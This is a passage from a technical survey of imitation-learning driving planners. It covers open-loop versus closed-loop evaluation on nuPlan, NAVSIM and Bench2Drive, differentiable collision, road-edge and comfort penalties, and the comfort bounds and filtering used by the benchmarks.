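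Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator drives, the expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the imitator trains again on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the extra cost with DAgger grows only in proportion to $T$.

DAgger needs an expert it can query, so a recording of a human driver is not enough. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the openpilot driving system to closed-loop driving, points out that once the car leaves the human's path, the recording describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic. In the CARLA simulator, researchers can query an expert program instead.

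The quadratic bound counts discrete mistakes, but steering and acceleration vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even when the vehicle itself is stable. The growth comes from feedback between an imperfect planner and the car. If that feedback enlarged a deviation by 5 per cent at each step, 1 centimetre would become 15 metres after 150 steps. Changing the learning procedure alone cannot rule out this growth, so *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies changes to how the imitator acts and how the expert collects data.

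### Recordings with almost no crashes

Human drivers rarely crash, so imitation data contain almost no crashes. In the unfiltered NAVSIM recordings, human drivers score 99.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, and Dauner and colleagues attribute many of the apparent failures to faulty bounding boxes around other objects. In the filtered training scenes, the score is 100. A network trained on these scenes has no examples of plans that led to a collision and few examples of near misses.

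Averaging the error over all scenes also gives rare dangers little weight. Suppose one scene in a thousand calls for hard braking, and a planner that fails to brake ends up 10 metres from the human's position. That failure adds only 1 centimetre to the average error, so the planner could offset it by following the human 1 centimetre more closely in every other scene.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested planners trained by imitation at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. They sorted ten-second segments by how likely a planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. The imitation planners failed much more often in the harder segments. Training only on the hardest 1 per cent made plain imitation worse, probably because it left 40,000 segments to learn from instead of 6.4 million. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping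 clear of vehicles and road edges, reduced failures in the hardest segments by 38 per cent. Other researchers add collision penalties directly to the imitation loss.

### The 2023 results on nuPlan

In their 2023 paper, Dauner and colleagues compared nuPlan's open-loop score, which rewards closeness to the human's path, with its closed-loop score (CLS) for several planners:

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | CLS, replayed traffic | CLS, reacting traffic |
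|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules and learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open, a small network trained with an L1 loss, had the highest open-loop score. Its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, so it cannot react to other road users, but it still matched human paths better than planners that can. In one closed-loop scenario, its errors built up until the car left the road.

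PDM-Open's inputs help explain the gap. In a version without the centre line, adding the car's last two seconds of motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut the closed-loop score in replayed traffic from 50 to 34. Past motion predicts well what the human did next in a recording, but when the planner drives, past motion includes the planner's own errors, which the network then continues. PlanCNN does not use the car's own state, which may be why it had the best closed-loop scores of the learned planners.

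A planner's open-loop score can double while its closed-loop score stays the same. PDM-Hybrid copies PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of each plan and adds learned corrections to the rest. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does under PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score rises from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues applied the corrections to the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell to 58.

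Learned planners have improved since then. In *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), Diffusion Planner, which also learns from recorded driving, scored 0.82 out of 1 in closed loop on a small set of nuPlan scenarios. But rule-based planners still have an advantage in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81 per cent of cases and the best of 20 learned planners in 62 per cent.

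### Comparing published planners

Wang and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in more recent results by comparing published open-loop and closed-loop scores. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and the Driving Score on Bench2Drive. If L2 error predicted the ranking perfectly, the correlation would be −1, because a lower error should mean a higher score. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest Driving Score, while Hydra-NeXt had the highest Driving Score with an error of 0.92 metres.

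This is weak evidence in either direction. With seven planners, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The correlation calculated from the seven pairs in the paper's table is also −0.14 rather than −0.36. Leaving out TCP, an older planner that is last on both measures, changes it to +0.37, which would mean that planners further from the human path drive better.

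PDMS did much better, putting only 3 of the 28 pairs among eight planners in the wrong order. Two of these pairs involve SafeDrive, which ranked third on PDMS and fifth on Driving Score. In the third pair, DriveSuprim scored higher than SparseDriveV2 on PDMS but lower on Bench2Drive.

| Predictor of Driving Score | Rank correlation (8 planners) |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
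| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

Progress predicted the Driving Score better than collisions did. This does not show that collisions matter less, because the eight collision sub-scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5 and so barely separate the planners. Wang and colleagues suggest that cautious planners such as SafeDrive lose points on Bench2Drive for driving too slowly. That explanation does not fit these Driving Scores well, because they come from the protocol that reports speed separately.

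The correlations for L2 error and PDMS are not directly comparable because they cover different planners and use different versions of the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues also note that the planners differ in their networks and sensors, and that the Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner.

In a larger comparison, reported in the NAVSIM paper, Dauner and colleagues ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on nuPlan. PDMS agreed with the closed-loop score better than the displacement-based open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of that agreement arises because PDMS uses nearly the same tests as the closed-loop score.

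### When loss and failures fall together

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, found a much closer relationship at Waymo. They trained networks of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on 447,000 hours of driving. As training compute grew, the training loss fell and so did the distance between the predicted and human paths. The researchers then adapted the networks to follow a route and let them drive for 30 seconds at a time in simulation. The number of failed scenarios $\eta$ also fell with the compute $C$, roughly as

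$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{b} + K$$

where $b$ is negative and $K$ is the number of failures that more compute would not remove. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an imitation planner in another simulator. Its collision and off-road rates fell with more training data and levelled off at about 20,000 scenes.

The Waymo result does not show that minimising L1 or L2 is enough. The researchers trained the networks with cross-entropy over small movement steps, so the networks did not have to average different choices. At each step, the planner sampled 128 trajectories and chose one close to the others, with an adjustment for progress that the researchers tuned separately for each network. The definition of failure also favours imitation, because a scenario counted as failed if the planner caused a collision or travelled much more or less distance than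 the human driver.

Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as showing that the relationship does not hold across different designs, but that study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, tested only one design. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no relationship because the planners they compared differed in many ways at once.

That difference can account for most of the conflict. Suppose planner A is always 30 centimetres from the human path and never hits anything. Planner B is 10 centimetres away in 98 per cent of scenes, but in the other 2 per cent it is 5 metres away and crashes. B's average distance is about 20 centimetres, so B scores better than A despite its crashes. If more training data halve the share of bad scenes, B's average falls to about 15 centimetres and its crashes also halve. Average distance therefore falls as B gets safer, but it still ranks B above A.

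Even for a single planner, a lower distance does not guarantee better driving. Li and colleagues retrained the PlanTF planner 12 times, each time on seven groups of nuPlan scenes in turn. Changes in displacement and changes in closed-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.77, so displacement distinguished the better retrained versions from the worse ones quite well. But 6 of the 12 had lower displacement than the original planner, even though all 12 had lower closed-loop scores.

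*Lao Siji* describes a similar case. Training its planner for longer on recorded driving gave the lowest displacement error among the related versions, but also added the most scenes with an at-fault failure. Li and colleagues recommend using displacement error to detect a collapsed planner, and closed-loop tests to decide whether a new version should replace the old one.

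## Smooth penalties for collisions and leaving the road

L1 and L2 losses charge a planner as much for drifting towards a kerb as for drifting into an empty lane. To correct this, researchers often add penalties to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_{\text{col}}\,L_{\text{col}} + \lambda_{\text{road}}\,L_{\text{road}}$$

Here $L_{\text{col}}$ grows when the plan runs into another road user, and $L_{\text{road}}$ grows when it leaves the road. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each penalty counts relative to imitation error. The benchmarks' own collision and road tests cannot be used as these penalties because their values are constant on either side of contact. Each design therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a quantity that changes gradually as the car moves, usually an area of overlap or a distance.

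### Overlap on a grid

*ChauffeurNet* (2018), an imitation planner that also drove a real car, divides its surroundings into 400 by 400 pixels, each 20 centimetres wide. For each future time step $k$, the network predicts a map $B_k$ of the probability that the ego vehicle will cover each pixel. A second map, $\text{Obj}_k$, is 1 wherever the recording shows another road user and 0 elsewhere. The collision loss multiplies the two maps and averages over the $W \times H$ pixels:

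$$L_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

If the network gives a probability of 0.30 to a pixel that a parked car covers, lowering it to 0.29 reduces the sum by 0.01, so the loss has a slope. The road loss works the same way, with a map that is 1 everywhere off the road.

Human drivers almost never collide, so a network that imitates them well puts its probability on empty road and the collision loss is close to zero. *ChauffeurNet* notes that the loss would matter only early in training. To keep it active, the researchers shifted the midpoint of some recorded drives by up to half a metre in each direction, changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth path back to the original endpoint. Some of the altered drives hit other cars or left the road. The altered drives were given a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the planner would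 not learn to swerve.

ChauffeurNet outputs its occupancy map separately from the waypoints that the car follows, so the penalty changes the waypoints only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization* (2021) draws the planned car itself onto the grid with a differentiable operation, so the penalty's gradient reaches the waypoints directly. It uses separate maps for obstacles, areas off the road, areas off the planned route and areas behind a red light. *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* (2024), which trains simulated road users, measures the area of each vehicle's box that lies outside the drivable surface.

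*ReflectDrive-2* (2026) uses a version of the penalty suited to planners that output probabilities. It computes the probability $p$ that each planned waypoint falls in each cell of a grid, gives each cell a weight $C$ that depends on the road surface, and sums $-\log(1-p)\,C$ over all cells and waypoints. The slope of each term with respect to $p$ is $C/(1-p)$, so for a given off-road cell, the correction is five times as large at $p = 0.9$ as at $p = 0.5$.

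### Circles in place of rectangles

Two circles overlap when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii, which is much simpler to compute than the overlap of two rotated rectangles. *TrafficSim* (2021), a learned model of traffic, represents each vehicle by five circles. For each pair of vehicles it takes the two circles whose centres are closest. If $d$ is the distance between those centres and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the radii, the penalty is

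$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{d}{r_i + r_j} & d \le r_i + r_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty is 0 until the circles touch, then rises linearly to 1 when the centres coincide. *Urban Driver* (2021) uses the same formula with three circles per vehicle.

Circles do not fit a car well. If a car 4.8 metres long and 2.0 metres wide is divided into three equal pieces, each piece is 1.6 by 2.0 metres. A circle that covers one piece needs a radius of $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 1.0^2} = 1.28$ metres, so it extends 28 centimetres beyond the side of the car. When two such cars pass side by side with a gap of 0.4 metres, their centres are 2.4 metres apart but the radii add up to 2.56 metres, so the planner is penalised for a 0.16-metre overlap even though the cars do not touch.

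Using more circles shrinks the bulge at the sides but enlarges the one at the bumpers:

| Circles per car | Radius | Penalty starts at a side gap of | Penalty starts at a bumper gap of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 m | 3.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 3 | 1.28 m | 0.56 m | 0.96 m |
| 5 | 1.11 m | 0.22 m | 1.26 m |

Smaller circles instead miss some real collisions. Three circles of radius 1.0 metre remove the false overlap at the sides but leave the cars' corners uncovered. If one car is ahead of another and slightly to one side, their corners can overlap by almost 40 centimetres in both directions before any circles touch. The training penalty would then be 0 for a plan that NAVSIM would count as a crash and score 0.

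The penalty made only a small difference in *TrafficSim*. Adding it cut the share of simulated vehicles in a collision from 0.60 to 0.50 per cent and the rate of traffic-rule violations from 3.02 to 2.77 per cent. Letting the model act on its own outputs during training, without any collision penalty, had already cut the collision share from 2.32 to 0.60 per cent.

### Distance to cars and road edges

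VAD, an end-to-end planner from 2023, penalises distance directly:

$$\ell = \max(0,\; \delta - d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest road user or road boundary, and $\delta$ is a threshold the designers choose. This function is called a hinge because it is flat above the threshold and has a constant slope below it. VAD applies separate collision hinges to the sideways and lengthwise distances, with a larger threshold for the lengthwise one.

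Designers need the two thresholds because cars are longer than they are wide. Two 4.8-metre cars touch bumper to bumper when their centres are 4.8 metres apart, but cars in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes can have centres only 3.5 metres apart. A single threshold on the distance between centres must either penalise normal driving in neighbouring lanes or miss some rear-end crashes. With a threshold of 3 metres, a plan in which the car drives a metre into the one ahead receives no penalty, because the centres are still 3.8 metres apart.

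VAD's penalties are still in use. *MAPLE* (2026) adopts VAD's collision and boundary terms with the weights from earlier work, and *DriveMamba* (2026) adds the same terms and one for driving direction. *DriveSafer* (2026) also adds collision, drivable-area and comfort terms to a planner's original loss, and tests the planner on NAVSIM.

For road edges, many designers use a signed distance field. This is a grid that stores the distance from each cell to the nearest edge of the road, with positive values on the road and negative ones off it. Interpolating between cells gives a distance $S$ that varies continuously with position. PLUTO, a nuPlan planner from 2024, combines such a field with covering circles. For a circle of radius $R$ centred at $c$, and a safety margin $\epsilon$, the loss is

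$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; R + \epsilon - S(c)\big)$$

This loss distinguishes the two plans that L1 and L2 could not separate. In that example, the human driver kept 40 centimetres from the kerb, so the centre line of the 2-metre-wide car was 1.4 metres from it. With $R = 1.28$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the per-circle penalty is 0 for the plan half a metre to the left and 0.58 for the plan that mounts the kerb. But it is 0.08 for the human's path, although that path was legal and safe.

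*FeaXDrive* (2026) instead uses a distance field after training. While its diffusion planner generates a trajectory, the field's gradient pushes the trajectory away from the road edge.

A smooth penalty can also be learned. In the Waymax driving simulator, the collision and off-road functions return only true or false. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) trains a classifier to predict those values, then improves a plan by lowering its predicted probability of a collision or road departure. The classifier covers both kinds of failure, whereas approximating vehicles by two-dimensional Gaussians covers only collisions. The original difficulty partly remains, because as the classifier becomes more certain, its output approaches the step function it learned from and its slope shrinks everywhere except near the boundary.

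### Choosing the weights

When a collision penalty is added to the imitation loss, training can make the planner crash more often if its plans also move closer to the human path. Suppose the penalty is the depth of overlap in metres. A change to the network brings every plan 1 centimetre closer to the human path, but makes one plan in a thousand overlap another car by half a metre. The average imitation loss falls by 0.01 and the average collision penalty rises by 0.0005, so gradient descent will favour the change unless $\lambda_{\text{col}}$ is above 20. PDMS would gain almost nothing from the extra centimetre and would lose about 0.1 points out of 100 to the crashes.

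Raising the collision weight $\lambda_{\text{col}}$ can make the safety margin override the human driver's path. Suppose the penalty applies within 1 metre of an obstacle, and the human driver passed a parked car with 0.6 metres to spare. Under an L1 loss, each centimetre further from the parked car adds 1 unit of imitation error and removes $\lambda_{\text{col}}$ units of penalty. If the weight is below 1, the best plan stays on the human path despite the penalty. If it is above 1, the best plan moves the full 40 centimetres away, even if that takes the car over the centre line.

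Designers mostly set these weights by trial and error. *DriveMamba* adjusts them until the different losses have about the same magnitude, which does not ensure that a crash is penalized more than a small imitation error. Patapati and Srinivasan (2025), in *Early Goal-Guided Multi-Scale Fusion for Real-Time Vision–Language Driving*, give the collision penalty a weight of 0.05 relative to the imitation error in steering and speed. They apply it if the next second of driving would intersect an obstacle. Taken literally, that rule is another step function with no slope. They tested the effect of removing the smoothness penalty but not the collision penalty, so the collision penalty's contribution is unknown.

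*ChauffeurNet* reports a more informative test, in which five versions of the planner had to drive past a car parked at the side of the road in 20 variations. Four versions hit the car about half of the time. One of these used the collision and road penalties at full weight, and another used the same penalties with the imitation losses at half weight. The fifth version ignored the imitation losses on a random half of the training examples and hit the car 10 per cent of the time.

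This last result is odd, because dropping imitation on half of the examples gives it the same average weight, and so the same expected gradient, as halving it everywhere. The gain must therefore come from the added randomness, from how the optimiser responded to it, or from chance. The fifth version did worse than the one with halved imitation when it came up behind a slow car, because it grazed the left edge of the road in two runs while trying to pass.

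In 2025, Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Differentiable Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Module for Unsupervised Trajectory Optimization*, let the training process set the weights. Their module takes waypoints from an existing planner and adjusts them. For the lane boundary, they first compute a violation

$$g = |d_{\text{lat}}| - \left(\frac{w}{2} - \epsilon\right)$$

where $d_{\text{lat}}$ is the car's distance from the lane centre, $w$ is the lane width and $\epsilon$ is a margin. The penalty is $\lambda\,\log(1 + e^{\beta g})$, a rounded hinge whose sharpness depends on $\beta$. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the network to lower the total loss, and the other changes each $\lambda$ to raise it, so a rule that the plans keep breaking gains weight.

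In the textbook form of this method, the weight falls again once plans satisfy the rule by a margin. In the published algorithm, the weights can only rise because the rounded hinge is always above zero, although they rise slowly when violations are rare.

Huang and colleagues applied the module to the output of SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes, an urban driving dataset with 6,019 test samples. Collisions fell from 49 to 11 and boundary violations from 17 to 3. They counted a collision when a plan came within a set safety distance of another road user, a criterion close to the quantity the module minimises. They left closed-loop testing for future work.

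### Missing and misleading slopes

Most of these penalties are zero until the car is within a set distance of something, however fast the car is approaching it. Suppose a plan ends with the car 10 metres behind a stationary lorry and still travelling at 15 m/s. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of more than 11 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can brake. The time to collision is 0.67 seconds, so the plan fails the time-to-collision test in both nuPlan and NAVSIM, but a hinge penalty with a 3-metre threshold is still zero. A car that follows another at the same speed with a 1-metre gap passes the test but incurs the penalty throughout.

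The slope can also vanish once the overlap is deep. If a plan puts the whole ego vehicle inside the outline of a long lorry, the overlap is the vehicle's full 9.6 square metres. Moving the vehicle half a metre along the lorry doesn't change that area, so an area-based penalty has no slope to guide the plan out of the collision.

When circles represent the cars, the penalty's slope may point the wrong way. Suppose a plan runs 2.4 metres into the back of a stationary car, exactly in line with it. With three circles per car, the closest centres are 0.8 metres apart and the penalty is 0.69. Stopping 0.8 metres earlier would reduce the overlap, but two of the centres would coincide and the penalty would rise to 1. Gradient descent would leave the plan where it is. With a slight sideways offset, it would move the plan out of the overlap, but by steering through the side of the other car instead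 of braking.

In *Learning from Experience for Rapid Generation of Local Car Maneuvers*, Kicki, Gawron and colleagues (2020) handle deep overlaps with a loss that, when the planned car touches an obstacle, adds up the distances from five points on the car to a collision-free path found beforehand by a conventional search algorithm. The gradient leads back to free space from any depth. Without contact the term is zero, so the network can still find a better path than the reference. However, the loss jumps at contact, and a plan that clears an obstacle by a centimetre is not penalised. On 8,128 test problems involving short manoeuvres around obstacles on fixed maps, the trained network found a valid path within 50 milliseconds in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for the best conventional planner.

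A penalty for leaving the road can pull a planned path to the wrong side of an obstacle. *SafeMVDrive* (2025), which generates videos of dangerous traffic, pulls each off-road point towards the nearest point on the road. If a path crosses a 2-metre-wide traffic island and one of its points lies 1.1 metres in, the nearest road is on the far side, so the penalty pulls that point towards a lane where traffic may be coming the other way.

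A penalty also applies only at the planner's own time steps, so it can miss collisions between them. *TrafficSim* uses half-second steps. At 15 m/s, a 4.8-metre car moves 7.5 metres per step, which leaves a 2.7-metre gap between its successive outlines. A pedestrian standing in that gap adds nothing to the loss, although the benchmarks' more frequent checks would catch the collision.

### Fault and the motion of others

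The benchmarks don't count a collision against a planner when a replayed car hits it from behind, but a penalty on overlap or distance still applies. If the planner brakes a little earlier than the human did, the gradient may push it to go faster to avoid the recorded car behind.

*SafeMVDrive* adds a rule about which vehicle should give way. Only a moving vehicle incurs the penalty, and the gradient treats the other vehicle's position as fixed. A moving car therefore avoids a stationary one, and the stationary car stays where it is. When both cars are moving, however, the one in front is still penalized because of the one behind.

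Computing a collision penalty also requires the future positions of other road users. During training, a recording supplies their actual motion, which *DriveSafer* uses for its collision loss. On the road, the planner has only predictions. VAD uses predictions in training too, but only the most likely motion of each road user. If a pedestrian has a 60 per cent chance of waiting and a 40 per cent chance of crossing, VAD does not penalise a plan that passes through the crossing path. *PPAD* (2023) instead computes the collision loss for every predicted motion and multiplies each loss by the motion's probability, so the same plan incurs 40 per cent of the full penalty.

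Planners that predict and plan together can also lower the loss by changing the prediction. Huang and colleagues' module outputs paths for the ego vehicle and the surrounding road users, and its collision term depends on the distance between them. Moving another car's predicted path away therefore reduces the penalty as much as moving the ego vehicle's path does. A term that ties each road user to a target position three seconds ahead limits this but does not rule it out.

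### The same terms as losses and as rewards

Reinforcement learning uses collision and road terms differently. They become part of a reward, a number that training tries to raise by testing different actions, so they need no gradient. *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses in one planner. The planner builds an eight-second trajectory one pose at a time, in one-second steps, and produces up to 60 candidates for different routes and speeds. A selector that partly relies on handwritten rules then picks one.

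One group of planners was trained by imitation, with the collision and road terms as optional differentiable losses. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, with the same terms as optional rewards. Both groups also had a term for displacement from the human path. The closed-loop results come from 261 nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic. The last two columns come from a separate open-loop test and give the average value of the collision and road terms over all candidate trajectories, with the maximum in brackets. Lower values are better in these two columns.

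| Training | Added terms | CLS | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Comfort | Collision term | Road term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 93.41 | 98.85 | 98.85 | 93.87 | 96.15 | 0.17 (0.47) | 0.09 (0.40) |
| Imitation | collision | 93.67 | 99.23 | 98.85 | 94.63 | 94.23 | 0.16 (0.43) | 0.07 (0.27) |
| Imitation | road | 93.12 | 98.46 | 98.84 | 92.88 | 94.21 | 0.15 (0.44) | 0.08 (0.30) |
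| Imitation | both | 93.32 | 98.46 | 98.46 | 94.05 | 95.77 | 0.15 (0.43) | 0.09 (0.39) |
| Reinforcement | none | 90.44 | 97.49 | 96.91 | 93.33 | 90.73 | 0.17 (0.49) | 0.14 (0.51) |
| Reinforcement | both | 94.07 | 99.22 | 99.22 | 95.06 | 91.09 | 0.12 (0.39) | 0.05 (0.22) |

With 261 scenarios, each scenario is worth about 0.38 points. The collision loss raised the collision score from 98.85 to 99.23, which is one fewer crash and matches the score from reinforcement learning. The road loss left the drivable-area score unchanged and lowered CLS by 0.29 points, less than one scenario is worth. The road loss therefore showed no benefit in closed loop, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

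Reinforcement learning had the highest CLS, 94.07 against 93.67 for the best imitation version. That lead also amounts to about one scenario. Its comfort score was 3.1 points lower, or about eight scenarios, a larger difference than any between the two versions' collision or drivable-area scores. Comfort has a weight of only 2 in 16, so the lower score reduces reinforcement learning's CLS by about 0.4 points.

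Together, the added terms raised CLS by 3.6 points as rewards and lowered it by 0.1 as losses, the clearest contrast between the two methods. This is partly because reinforcement learning on displacement alone started 3 points lower and had more room to improve. Reinforcement learning also produced the candidate trajectories with the lowest average collision and road terms of all six versions.

*CarPlanner* attributes the difference to timing. In its imitation version, the loss at each time step depends directly on the pose at that step, and its gradient does not reach the earlier poses that led there. If the car enters a bend too fast and leaves the road two seconds later, the loss corrects the off-road pose but not the entry speed. In reinforcement learning, each action also gets credit or blame for later rewards.

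This explanation probably accounts for only part of the result. Zhang and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.1, so a reward's weight falls tenfold with each second of delay. A crash two seconds after an action counts a hundredth as much as an immediate one, which gives the planner a short effective horizon. They also describe the restriction on the loss as part of their current implementation. Other designs, including *TrafficSim*, let the gradient flow back through earlier steps.

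The table also compares two separately tuned planners, which differ in more than the role of the two terms. The imitation planner was trained with parts of the car's past motion hidden, and its trajectory generator and selector shared network layers. The reinforcement-learning planner did neither, because Zhang and colleagues found that both choices helped imitation and hurt reinforcement learning. The selector can also reject a dangerous candidate before the car follows it, so closed-loop scores may hide differences between the generators.

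Chance could explain the smaller gaps. When Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the planner, which samples its actions at random, CLS varied by about 0.3 points between random seeds. That is close to reinforcement learning's 0.4-point lead.

The shape of the shared function is also unclear. The main paper describes the reward as −1 if a pose collides or leaves the road and 0 otherwise, but according to the supplement, the losses and rewards use identical code apart from the gradient. A function with only those two values would have no slope to train on, so the version used as a loss must have been smoother than the main paper describes. The result may not carry over to penalties with a different shape, such as PLUTO's distance field or VAD's hinge.

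## Smooth penalties for acceleration and jerk

Unlike collision penalties, comfort penalties can use quantities that already vary smoothly with the plan, mainly acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A car that brakes steadily at 2 m/s² has no jerk. If its braking builds from 0 to 2 m/s² over half a second, the jerk during that time is 4 m/s³, and passengers feel a lurch. Training penalties can still fail to match comfort tests, because most tests compare the largest value in a drive with a limit, while the usual penalty takes an average.

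### The bounds and the filter

The official metric description from nuPlan gives these bounds for its comfort test:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Turning rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Turning acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |
| Forward or backward jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk, in any direction | 8.37 m/s³ |

The evaluator smooths the motion before applying these bounds, because computing jerk from sampled accelerations amplifies noise. If one sample is 0.1 m/s² too low and the next is 0.1 m/s² too high, the jerk between them is wrong by 2 m/s³. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), nuPlan uses a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a parabola to a sliding window of samples. The window lasts 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk.

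For jerk, the window holds 15 samples. Away from the ends of the drive, the slope of the fitted parabola at the middle sample is

$$j_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{k=-7}^{7} k\,a_{i+k}$$

where $a_{i+k}$ is the acceleration $k$ tenths of a second after sample $i$. Suppose a car goes from coasting to braking at 3.5 m/s² within a tenth of a second. Its jerk is 35 m/s³, but the formula gives only 3.5, so the car passes.

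The bounds therefore make sense only with the filter that nuPlan uses. Bench2Drive adopted the bounds for CARLA, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in its code. The code is written for ten samples a second, but CARLA records twenty, which doubles every jerk value. It also smooths over a much shorter window and compares turning rates in degrees with bounds in radians, so a car that turns at 1 degree per second exceeds a bound meant to be 54 degrees per second.

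### History and extended comfort

NAVSIM v2's history comfort test applies the nuPlan bounds to the plan together with the human driving just before it. Cao and colleagues show a plan that fails because the turning acceleration exceeds its bound at the moment the planner takes over. A penalty computed from the plan alone would miss this violation, but a designer could include the recorded human driving in the training loss.

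For the extended comfort test, the evaluator takes the stretch of time that two successive plans share and computes the root-mean-square difference in each signal $s$:

$$d_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s^{\text{new}}_t - s^{\text{old}}_t\right)^2}$$

where $T$ is the number of overlapping time steps. The limits are 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for turning rate and 0.1 rad/s² for turning acceleration.

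A squared penalty on the difference between plans would match this test well, because both use an average of squares. The usual penalty on jerk within one plan matches it poorly. If one plan brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and the next at 3 m/s², the acceleration difference is 1.0 m/s² and the pair fails, even though neither plan has any jerk. Two plans with the same violent jolt at the same moment pass despite their high jerk.

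The test can also miss a switch between braking and speeding up because, according to Zhu and colleagues, the evaluator compares only the magnitudes of acceleration and jerk, not their direction. For example, a plan that speeds up at 2 m/s² can follow one that brakes at 2 m/s² with almost no measured difference in acceleration.

Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics* adapts the score for an open-source driving system and departs from Cao and colleagues' formula in one respect. It counts an extended-comfort failure even when the human driver also failed, because this test compares the planner only with itself.

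### The average and the worst moment

The usual comfort penalty is a mean of squares:

$$L_{\text{comfort}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lambda_a a_i^2 + \lambda_j j_i^2\right)$$

The weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_j$ set how much acceleration and jerk contribute to the penalty. Researchers also use averages of squared acceleration and squared jerk to report comfort. For example, *Rigid Communication Topologies* (2024), a study of vehicles driving in convoy, averages both across the vehicles.

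Squaring gives large jerks more influence, but a squared-jerk loss can still penalise a long period of mild jerk as much as one sharp jolt. For example, two very different four-second drives can have the same loss. In the first, a gentle rocking motion, the jerk alternates between +2 and −2 m/s³ every half-second. In the second, the jerk is zero except during a quarter-second burst, when it is +8 m/s³ for an eighth of a second and then −8 m/s³ for another eighth. The mean squared jerk is $2^2 = 4$ for the rocking motion and $8^2 \times 0.25/4 = 4$ for the burst, but without a filter, only the burst breaks the 4.13 bound.

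nuPlan's filter changes the result. The table adds a stronger rocking motion and an ordinary driving manoeuvre, in which the driver stops speeding up at 2 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s², with the change spread evenly over one second. Jerks are in m/s³.

| Motion over four seconds | Mean squared jerk | Largest jerk | Largest jerk after filtering | nuPlan's jerk test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle rocking, ±2 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | pass |
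| Quarter-second burst, ±8 | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | pass |
| Strong rocking, ±4 | 16 | 4 | 0.1 | pass |
| Speeding up, then braking | 6.25 | 5 | 4.3 | fail |

The filter removes almost all of the burst, because the acceleration rises by only 1 m/s² and returns to its old value well within the window. It also removes most of the rocking, because the ups and downs nearly cancel. The speeding-up-then-braking manoeuvre fails because the acceleration changes by 5 m/s² and stays at the new value. Its mean squared jerk is less than half that of the strong rocking, so training a planner on the squared loss would favour this manoeuvre over the strong rocking, even though it is the only motion in the table that fails.

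### A pull towards slow driving

The squared loss has the opposite fault within the bounds, where the test is satisfied but the loss still has a slope. Suppose a human driver sets off from a green light at a steady 2 m/s² and covers 16 metres in four seconds. A planner learns to set off at a steady acceleration $a$, with a loss that adds the mean squared position error to $\lambda$ times the squared acceleration:

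$$L(a) = 12.8\,(a-2)^2 + \lambda a^2$$

The factor 12.8 comes from averaging the squared position error over the four seconds. The minimum is at

$$a = \frac{25.6}{12.8+\lambda}$$

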